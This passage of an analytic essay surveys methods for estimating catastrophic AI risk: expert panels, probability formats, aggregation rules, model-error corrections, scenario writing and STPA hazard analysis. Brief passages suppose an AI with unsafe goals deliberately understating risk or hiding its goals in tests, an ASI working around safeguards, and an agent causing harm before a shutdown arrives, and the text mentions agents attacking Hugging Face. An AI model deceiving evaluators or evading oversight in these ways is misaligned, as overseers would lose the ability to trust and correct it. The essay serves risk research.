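FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Wave 9, described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is the latest to focus on catastrophic risk. FRI asked participants for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put this at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

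For most of the 24 risks in the MIT study, experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, over thirty times the LEAP figure. The two panels don't necessarily disagree, because a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe only in the MIT study.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, and the LEAP experts gave 2% to the much broader outcome of losing a tenth of humanity. This difference is weak evidence that experts became less worried while AI advanced rapidly, because FRI recruited the two panels separately and the tournament's experts came disproportionately from effective altruism. A change between waves of LEAP would be better evidence, provided that FRI asks mostly the same people the same question.

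*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all of LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects some AI milestone in 2040 and another in 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Each forecast has a variance of 10², or 100. The variance between the two central dates is also 100, so the total is 200, a standard deviation of about 14 years. A modeller who used only the central dates would leave out half of the variance.

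Murphy and colleagues also note that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Company leaders see unreleased systems but have commercial reasons to expect rapid progress, so it isn't obvious whether a modeller should trust them or the LEAP forecasters on timing.

### How much the format matters

Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples of other probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

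The answers in percentages were 750,000 times as high for extinction and 600,000 times as high for extinction caused by AI. People rarely give percentages below 1%, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 2%. After reading about lightning, the same person might express the same vague opinion as one in ten million. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. In experiments on other unlikely hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", which suggests that the format matters by itself.

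An FRI employee expected the format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format changed superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The AI Impacts surveys also use percentages, so the same doubt applies to them.

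Percentages and "1 in N" frequencies are both valid formats, so an organiser can show each estimate both ways, next to a familiar comparison, and ask whether the expert still accepts it. For example, 3% is about 1 in 33, slightly more likely than rolling a double six. If an expert accepts "3%" but finds "slightly more likely than a double six" absurd, the estimate shouldn't go into a model yet.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

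In April and May 2023, FRI tried a more intensive kind of discussion, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, online and in video calls. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

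They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment didn't count if people remained numerous and reasonably rich.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
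| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk since GPT-4's release. The debate itself therefore changed estimates even less than the table suggests. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

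#### Looking for a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of these would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative one with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent because

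0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

An expert's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates. If they expect the answer to a question to lower their estimate on average, they should lower it now.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair, one from each group, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a 5% reduction. FRI's summary of the project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, suggests that there is probably no single question that would settle a disagreement this large, because if there were, the two sides would already disagree less.

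The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants tended to care most about questions on alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would revise their estimates in response to real demonstrations. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to what they wanted than anything available in 2023, though it doesn't show that a system can replicate itself and resist shutdown. Evidence about the near-term economic effects of AI, which people often bring up in these debates, would not have changed either group's estimates much.

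#### What the groups disagreed about

The groups nearly agreed about when powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

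The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Much of the gap between the groups' 2100 figures therefore comes from how quickly things could go wrong and how severe an outcome has to be to count. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

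The disagreement is mostly about the later parts of the chain, as it was between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his premises. A better forecast of when AGI will arrive would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

The two groups' estimates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that this is because people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would happen, whereas people who expect continuity can point to the past itself. That explanation may well be right, but it doesn't make long arguments any more reliable.

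Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Participants may defer to their peers or assume that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Either way, a group's eleven estimates provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would.

### Combining the answers

Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 12%. The arithmetic mean is 6.2%. To take the geometric mean of the odds, convert each probability to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert back:

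0.004 / 0.996 = 0.00402 and 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136

√(0.00402 × 0.136) = 0.0234

0.0234 / 1.0234 = 2.3%.

The arithmetic mean is right if we think one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert, as in Froolow's possible worlds. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have roughly the same information but whose errors multiply or divide the correct odds, because these errors tend to cancel out when averaged this way. For example, if one expert doubles the correct odds and another halves them, the geometric mean of their odds is correct.

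The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether we combine the experts' estimates before or after updating on new evidence, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose both experts see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to 3.9% and 57.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 19%. Updating the original 2.3% on the same evidence also gives 19%. With the arithmetic mean, averaging the new estimates gives 31%, but updating the original 6.2% gives 40%. These results differ because the evidence should also change how much we trust each expert, while a simple average keeps the weights fixed.

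Neither average works if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both started at 1%, and each then found an independent reason to multiply the odds by ten. Each would say 9%, so any average of the two would also be 9%. Someone who knew both reasons would multiply the odds by a hundred and get 50%. This problem is probably small for ASI, because most experts have read the same arguments, but an organiser can only check this by asking experts for their reasons as well as their probabilities.

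With larger panels, the median is a third option. The next table shows how each method treats a single outlier among ten experts.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 10%, one of one in a trillion | 9% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 50% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high outliers and the geometric mean to very low ones. An answer of exactly zero, which some participants in the 2022 tournament gave, makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. The median ignores a single outlier of either kind, which is helpful if the outlier is a typing error but not if it comes from the only participant who noticed something important.

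#### When to report two camps

A single average is least useful when the answers form two separate clusters, as in the adversarial collaboration. If everyone in that study had given their group's final median, the arithmetic mean of all 22 answers would be about 10%, which neither group believes. The median would depend on which group had more participants. It would be 0.12% with twelve sceptics and ten concerned participants, and 20% with the numbers reversed.

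It is better to report the two camps' estimates separately and say which premises divide them. A reader who needs one number can then choose how much weight to give each camp. The risk is 2.1% with a tenth of the weight on the concerned group and the rest on the sceptics, and 10% with equal weights. Almost all of the total comes from the concerned group's estimate, so the weight on that group is the most important input, and a single published average does not show that weight.

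A modeller should also run the model separately for each camp and combine only the results. Suppose one camp gives two premises 80% and 50%, and the other gives them 20% and 1%. Multiplying each camp's answers gives 40% and 0.2%, which average about 20%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% and 25.5%, which multiply to about 13%. The second calculation mixes the camps' answers, as Froolow's simulation did with those of individual respondents.

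Splitting experts into two camps isn't always worth the extra complication. If their answers are spread evenly around a centre and they can't say why they differ, the camps would be artificial. The camp labels can also exaggerate how much the experts differ in practice. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration described a 1% risk as high, and one thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

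### Asking AI systems instead

Panels of human experts are slow and expensive. In SaferAI's ransomware model, simulated experts were poor substitutes for the human panel because their estimates were much lower. Nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast the probability of catastrophic events. FRI argues that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, and that automation lets it track changes in almost real time. The accuracy comparison can only cover questions with known answers, so it gives no more assurance about forecasts of ASI risk than a human superforecaster's record does.

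Asking AI about AI risk is also circular, because language models learn from text that includes published estimates of the risk and arguments about those estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a figure close to those from human surveys, as we would expect if the models had partly absorbed those surveys. Treating the agreement as independent support would mean counting the same opinions twice.

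Adding more models helps less than adding more people, because the models learn from similar data. If n forecasters make errors of the same size and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) r.

With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average forecast is 0.82 times that of a single forecast, so the ten are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Prompting one model to play ten different experts could be even worse, because the role may change the style of the answer more than the knowledge behind it.

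An AI model's estimate of this risk may also be biased, because its developer trains it in how to discuss sensitive topics and has an interest in what it tells people about the danger of AI. A model with unsafe goals might also deliberately give a low estimate, just as it might hide those goals in a test.

AI systems are more useful for testing the questions. An organiser can put the same question to a model thousands of times, with no memory of earlier answers, and vary the format, examples or order. If the model's estimate changes a hundredfold when the format switches from percentages to odds, the organiser should suspect the wording and try it on a few people before using it with a full panel. Models can also look for ambiguous terms, or collect the best arguments on each side for experts to read between rounds. The organiser should report the models' estimates separately from the human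 ones and not count the models as panel members.

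## Allowing for model error and missing scenarios

Better expert judgement improves a model's inputs, but it can't fix a model with the wrong structure. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The device yielded 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. More precise values for the other inputs would have made the designers more confident in their prediction without correcting the error.

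### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem. A calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

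A risk assessment supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

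They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** The background science is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which helps to keep it warm.
- **Model.** The theory is adequate, but somebody applies it badly or leaves something out, as at Castle Bravo.
- **Calculation.** Somebody makes a slip in the arithmetic or the code. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

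The probability that an argument has an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and a correct calculation (C) is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C). The last term is not conditional on T or M because people can calculate correctly with a bad model.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Physicists once put the risk that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom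 pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

Papers on ASI contain slips too, such as Barrett and Baum's contradictory wording about containment and Freitas-Groff's impossible averages. These slips are a reason not to set P(C) at 99.9%, though they don't show how large the risk is.

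### Correcting an ASI estimate

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the correction:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)].

Allowing for model error moves the estimate towards whatever the risk would be if the model were flawed. This raises an estimate of one in a million, because almost any alternative is higher. It will usually lower a high estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. The inputs below are invented.

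| Model's estimate | Chance that the model is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 59% |

Ord and colleagues thought the correction for model error would matter little for moderate probabilities, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That is right for well-tested physics, where the chance of a flaw is small. But nobody has tested a model of ASI risk against the event it describes, so a 30% chance of a serious flaw seems reasonable or even too low. With a chance that high, the correction can be large whatever the original estimate.

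Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report is a good example of where the upward correction matters. His overall estimate, 0.00002%, is the product of his six probabilities and makes no allowance for a mistake in his reasoning. If he allowed even a 5% chance of such a mistake, and adopted Carlsmith's original 5% in that case, his estimate would rise to about 0.25%, more than 10,000 times as high.

The downward correction applies to people whose confidence depends on a disputed theory. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers the possibility that moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral truths, and that a superintelligence might discover and follow them. The paper concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but not to zero, so the argument for existential risk still stands. That conclusion is correct but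 weak, because very few risks are exactly zero. The size of the reduction matters, since the doubt could lower an estimate of 50% to 45% or to 1%.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound, because a flaw in an argument for safety or danger doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The best estimate is probably what we would have believed without the model. The outside view in the MTAIR model plays roughly this role. A user who gives Carlsmith's premises three times as much weight as the outside view is in effect giving them a 75% chance of being a sound guide.

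The correction applies only to a model's output. Carlsmith tried to allow for his general doubts when he chose his probabilities, so applying the full correction to his 5% would count some of those doubts twice.

Ord and colleagues argue that this argument doesn't make every action look dangerous. A proof that dropping a pencil is harmless could be flawed, but without a plausible mechanism for harm, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a similar objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

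### Scenarios left out

A model may be correct about everything it covers and still leave out a scenario. ASI-PATH and most other models of ASI risk describe a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks of this kind from accumulative ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the accumulative version as a gradual build-up of threats and vulnerabilities until some trigger causes people to lose control. A tree whose top event requires one ASI to gain a decisive advantage cannot include this scenario.

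If a model's figure for takeover is correct, it is a lower bound on the total risk. But the figure may be too high, since a takeover can happen only if no other existential catastrophe happens first. Suppose a model gives takeover a 50% probability, and there is a 40% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control before anyone builds a system capable of takeover. If the 50% applies only when people haven't already lost control, the probability of takeover is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, which is lower than the model's figure. The total risk is 40% + 30%, or 70%, which is higher than the model's figure.

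Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes a risk estimate too low, but modellers also leave out safeguards, which makes it too high. It would therefore be a mistake to add a few points to every estimate to allow for the unknown.

### Layers of Swiss cheese

The psychologist James Reason pictured safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a version for AI by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which has four layers:

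1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
3. **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Humanity is destroyed if all four layers fail. Someone with no idea how well the layers work might give each one a 50% chance of failing, assuming that the earlier layers have failed. The risk is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

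Grossi argues that even this person should give a higher figure. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if people have managed to align it. He therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each half of the 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second half is left. Oversight now has a 25% chance of working, and the risk is

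0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%.

(Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI altogether, which must also have failed by this point. That brings the risk to 10.4%.

The structural point is good, since alignment and oversight are likely to fail together when AI supervises AI. But the numbers don't follow from ignorance. The original 50% for oversight was already conditional on alignment having failed, so subtracting the methods that need alignment counts that failure twice.

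The answer also depends on how we divide up the methods. If we list three that don't need aligned AI, such as confinement, human inspection and automatic shutdown, the failure of alignment rules out one method in four instead of one in two. The same reasoning then gives 7.8%, even though we have learned nothing new about AI.

Grossi's discussion of missing safeguards lowers the estimate instead. We don't know whether our list of possibilities is complete, a problem he calls **state-space uncertainty**. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all layer for "other survival stories". If this layer also has a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.1%. If we then discover that it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Assuming complete ignorance can therefore give answers between 0.39% and 10.4%, so it can't be a reason to raise the estimate.

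Grossi concludes from the catch-all that we probably can't give a number or even a range for the total risk, only a number conditional on what the catch-all contains. This seems too pessimistic for someone who has to make a decision, since they can still roughly judge the remainder, as with P(X | not A). But it is a good guide for publishing a model, which can report the risk from the listed scenarios separately from the allowance for everything else, so that readers can substitute their own allowance.

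His other category is **option uncertainty**, which is doubt about what an action will lead to. Suppose an accident frightens governments into banning research on powerful AI, and funding for safety research disappears too. If somebody eventually builds the AI anyway, people will have older and weaker methods of overseeing it than they would have had without the ban. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents may have led countries to stop developing reactors that would have been safer.

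A simple layered model can miss the way a failed attempt at one safeguard weakens another. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that scientific barriers won't stop powerful AI, alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and oversight has a 50% chance of failing if nobody tries a ban. Without an attempted ban, the risk is 25%. If a failed ban raises the chance that oversight fails to 70%, attempting one lowers the total risk only if it has more than about a 29% chance of success. A model that kept the chance of oversight failing at 50% would show any attempt at a ban as an improvement.

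### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Modellers can try to move scenarios out of the catch-all instead of guessing its size. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose pairing people who imagine catastrophes with insurance underwriters, who price risks. Their precedent is a US programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack, described down to the street corner and the wind direction.

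The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed account of one AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for the kinds of event that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
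5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

Carpenter and colleagues sort events into three groups: those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round moves one event from the third group to the second. This counteracts what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

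The expected yearly loss from each kind of event is its frequency, λ, multiplied by its average damage, ξ. An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $10 billion adds $50 million a year. If an analyst who never writes scenarios has probability π of thinking of the event anyway, their estimate falls short on average by

(1 − π) λ ξ.

With π at 40%, that is $30 million a year. For existential risk, the equivalent total is the probability that at least one of the scenarios happens.

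Carpenter and colleagues also want the writers and underwriters to work separately, to keep frightening stories from alarming the underwriters who assess them. They say this can temper excessive pessimism, but it does so in their mathematics because they assume that underwriters become more accurate as a story becomes more exaggerated. The procedure can raise a false alarm if the underwriters share the writers' fears, or hide a real danger if they are too complacent.

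A scenario that names the company, the month and the method of escape has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, although the detail may make it feel more likely. The underwriters should estimate the chance of anything sufficiently similar, and somebody has to draw the boundaries between scenarios so that the same event isn't counted twice. Detail is more clearly useful for finding safeguards. Carpenter and colleagues recommend scenarios with a turning point, where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, because this gives people something to prepare.

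Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers tend to invent variations on disasters they have already heard of, and that some scenarios may remain outside even a diverse team's imagination. They also note that malicious people could learn from the published stories and a misaligned AI could choose a plan that isn't in them, so the agency might have to keep some secret. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. That holds if, as their model assumes, the underwriters' errors average out. If underwriters consistently overprice imaginary disasters, each new story could make the total less accurate. Nobody has yet run the full procedure for AI, so we don't know how large these errors would be.

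### Looking for unsafe interactions

Scenario writers mostly look for dramatic failures. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis looks for accidents in which no part has failed. Its best-known form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. In outline, the analyst:

1. lists the losses to prevent, and the hazardous states that could lead to them
2. draws who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going down and the information coming back up
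3. asks how each command could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late
4. traces what could cause that to happen.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic company that uses AI agents to write its own software. One of the unsafe commands it identifies is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done harm. Suppose the monitoring system takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, staff take 20 minutes to approve a shutdown, and the agent needs only 40 minutes to do serious damage. The shutdown comes 10 minutes too late, even though the monitor worked, the staff made the right decision and the command was effective. A fault tree with nodes only for the failure of each part would count this as a success. An analyst could easily add a node for "the response is slower than the harm", but would first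 have to think of it, and STPA is a systematic way to find such failures.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for finding problems that arise from ordinary variation, even when everyone does their job acceptably. They describe how a company might gradually grant exceptions to its permissions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave the same few people to review a growing amount of code. Each change is sensible by itself, but they all weaken the safeguards at the same time. Code written by AI may also become the standard for judging later AI-written code, so a systematic fault could come to look normal. These are hidden causes that link inputs a simulation might treat as independent.

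A third method is to check published safety policies for missing responsibilities. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents give somebody the power to expand an AI system's deployment but don't name anyone who can reduce it. Companies may well have such a person without saying so.

The analysis by Carlucci and colleagues does not produce probabilities. They decline to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity because, without companies' internal records, the numbers would look better grounded than they are. They also expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents. The analysis is most useful as a source of nodes and arrows for a model whose probabilities come from elsewhere.

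It is also less suited to ASI than to present-day agents. The method based on ordinary variation assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards, but an ASI with unsafe goals might do so. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues say it is an open question whether their STPA framework can be applied to ASI. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary of their system around the company, so a modeller would need a further argument to link a company's loss of control over its software to humanity's loss of control over its future.

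### Rival models and what their agreement shows

Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. When physicists assessed whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, they used three arguments in sequence. Black holes that small should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones without destroying the Earth. If they lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

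If each of the three arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three also depend on one theory that has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three fail is about 2.1%. Adding more arguments that depend on the same theory cannot bring that chance below 2%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of such a number being wrong is far larger than the number itself.

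Models of ASI risk don't back each other up in this way. A sound argument that black holes evaporate is enough to establish safety, whereas a sound model of ASI might still give 5% or 50%. The usual way to combine rival models is to weight each one by the probability that it is the adequate one:

P(X) = P(X | M₁) P(M₁) + P(X | M₂) P(M₂) + … + P(X | none) P(none).

Suppose three models of the same outcome, over the same period, give 2%, 5% and 20%. Each has a 25% chance of being adequate, which leaves a 25% chance that none of them is. If the risk in that last case is 1%, the total is 7%. If it is 30%, the total is 14%. If all three models gave 5%, the total would still range from 4% to 11% as the risk in that last case went from 1% to 30%.

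Agreement between models helps if it makes the last case less likely, which depends on how people built the models. Froolow's model and MTAIR both start from Carlsmith's premises, so agreement between their results and his would be little evidence that those premises are the right ones. Ord and colleagues also warn that modellers who expect a particular answer are inclined to reach it.

If someone else repeats the calculation and gets the same result, an arithmetic error is less likely. If a chain of premises, a fault tree and a set of historical comparisons agree, the result is less likely to come from a flaw in the structure of any one of them. But all three could still share a mistaken theory, for example that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. To guard against shared assumptions, Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the assessors into a team that tries to be objective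 and a team that tries to demonstrate a danger, and having them repeatedly criticise each other's work. For ASI, it would make sense to add a third team that tries to show the risk is negligible.

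## Testing a model whose outcome has never occurred

Critics can find mistakes in a risk model by reading it, but the standard test is to compare its predictions with what happens. An insurer, for example, can check a flood risk model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is impossible for catastrophic AI risk because showing that a model is accurate requires the outcomes it is meant to help people prevent. Near misses might serve as substitutes, but records of them are poor.

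The lack of outcomes also makes it hard to choose between rival models. Weather forecasters can combine several models by giving more weight to those with more accurate past forecasts. An analyst who weights models of ASI risk has to judge their quality without such a record.

### What a safe century would show

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If the century passes safely, the first forecaster will have given the outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%. The evidence therefore favours the first by a factor of

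0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the first a 52% chance. If the risk in each century is independent of the others, it would take 32 safe centuries for the evidence to favour the first by a factor of 20, because 32 is the smallest whole number n for which 1.1ⁿ is at least 20. Checking every year instead of every century wouldn't help, because the forecasters' yearly survival probabilities still multiply to 99% and 90% over a century.

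| Forecasts for each century | Factor favouring the lower forecast after one safe century | Safe centuries needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 10% | 1.11 | 29 |
| 1% and 10% | 1.10 | 32 |
| 1% and 50% | 1.98 | 5 |
| 1% and 99.9% | 990 | 1 |

A century without an existential catastrophe from AI would be strong evidence against Yampolskiy's estimate of at least 99.9%, but would hardly help us choose between LeCun's 0.01% and Ord's 10%.

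Even 32 centuries is optimistic. If the danger peaks when people first create ASI, the centuries before then don't test how dangerous it is. The two forecasters may also be unsure about a single fact, such as whether anyone can control an ASI. One safe arrival would then answer that question, so they would agree about every later century and the factor would stay at 1.1.

A catastrophe would be much more informative, since it would favour the second forecaster by a factor of ten. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. This is an example of observer selection, in which the evidence people can see depends on their survival.

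Imagine 1,000 planets with civilisations like ours. Half face a 1% risk of extinction per century and the other half 10%. After ten centuries, about 452 civilisations survive on the safer planets and 174 on the others. Historians on all 626 surviving planets would find no past extinction of their own civilisation, so they would all calculate an extinction rate of zero.

People disagree about whether the survivors can treat their survival as evidence. Some say they can, because 72% of them live on the safer planets. Others say they can't, because they could never have observed anything else, so the factor of 1.1 should be 1. The disagreement makes little difference over one century, but it matters more for arguments from a long history, such as the early claim that the Earth's survival showed particle accelerators to be safe. It is less of a problem for permanent disempowerment, because people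 would still be alive to notice it.

People could try to gather better evidence, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect evidence usually requires somebody to build powerful AI. If there is a risk of extinction, building powerful AI increases that risk.

### Accuracy on short-term questions

We can't check a forecast about 2100 yet, but we can check how accurate the same forecasters were on questions that have already resolved. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 existential risk tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

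| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in general would have raised all four scores, so the true factor is smaller. If we count them as a single result, the factor is between about 2 and 4. That is still much stronger evidence than a safe century would provide.

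However, the tournament results are evidence about how fast AI improves. In the institute's later study of sceptics and concerned participants, the two groups nearly agreed about when powerful AI would arrive and disagreed about what would follow. A modeller could reasonably use the results to give the experts more weight on timelines, but not on whether containment would hold.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

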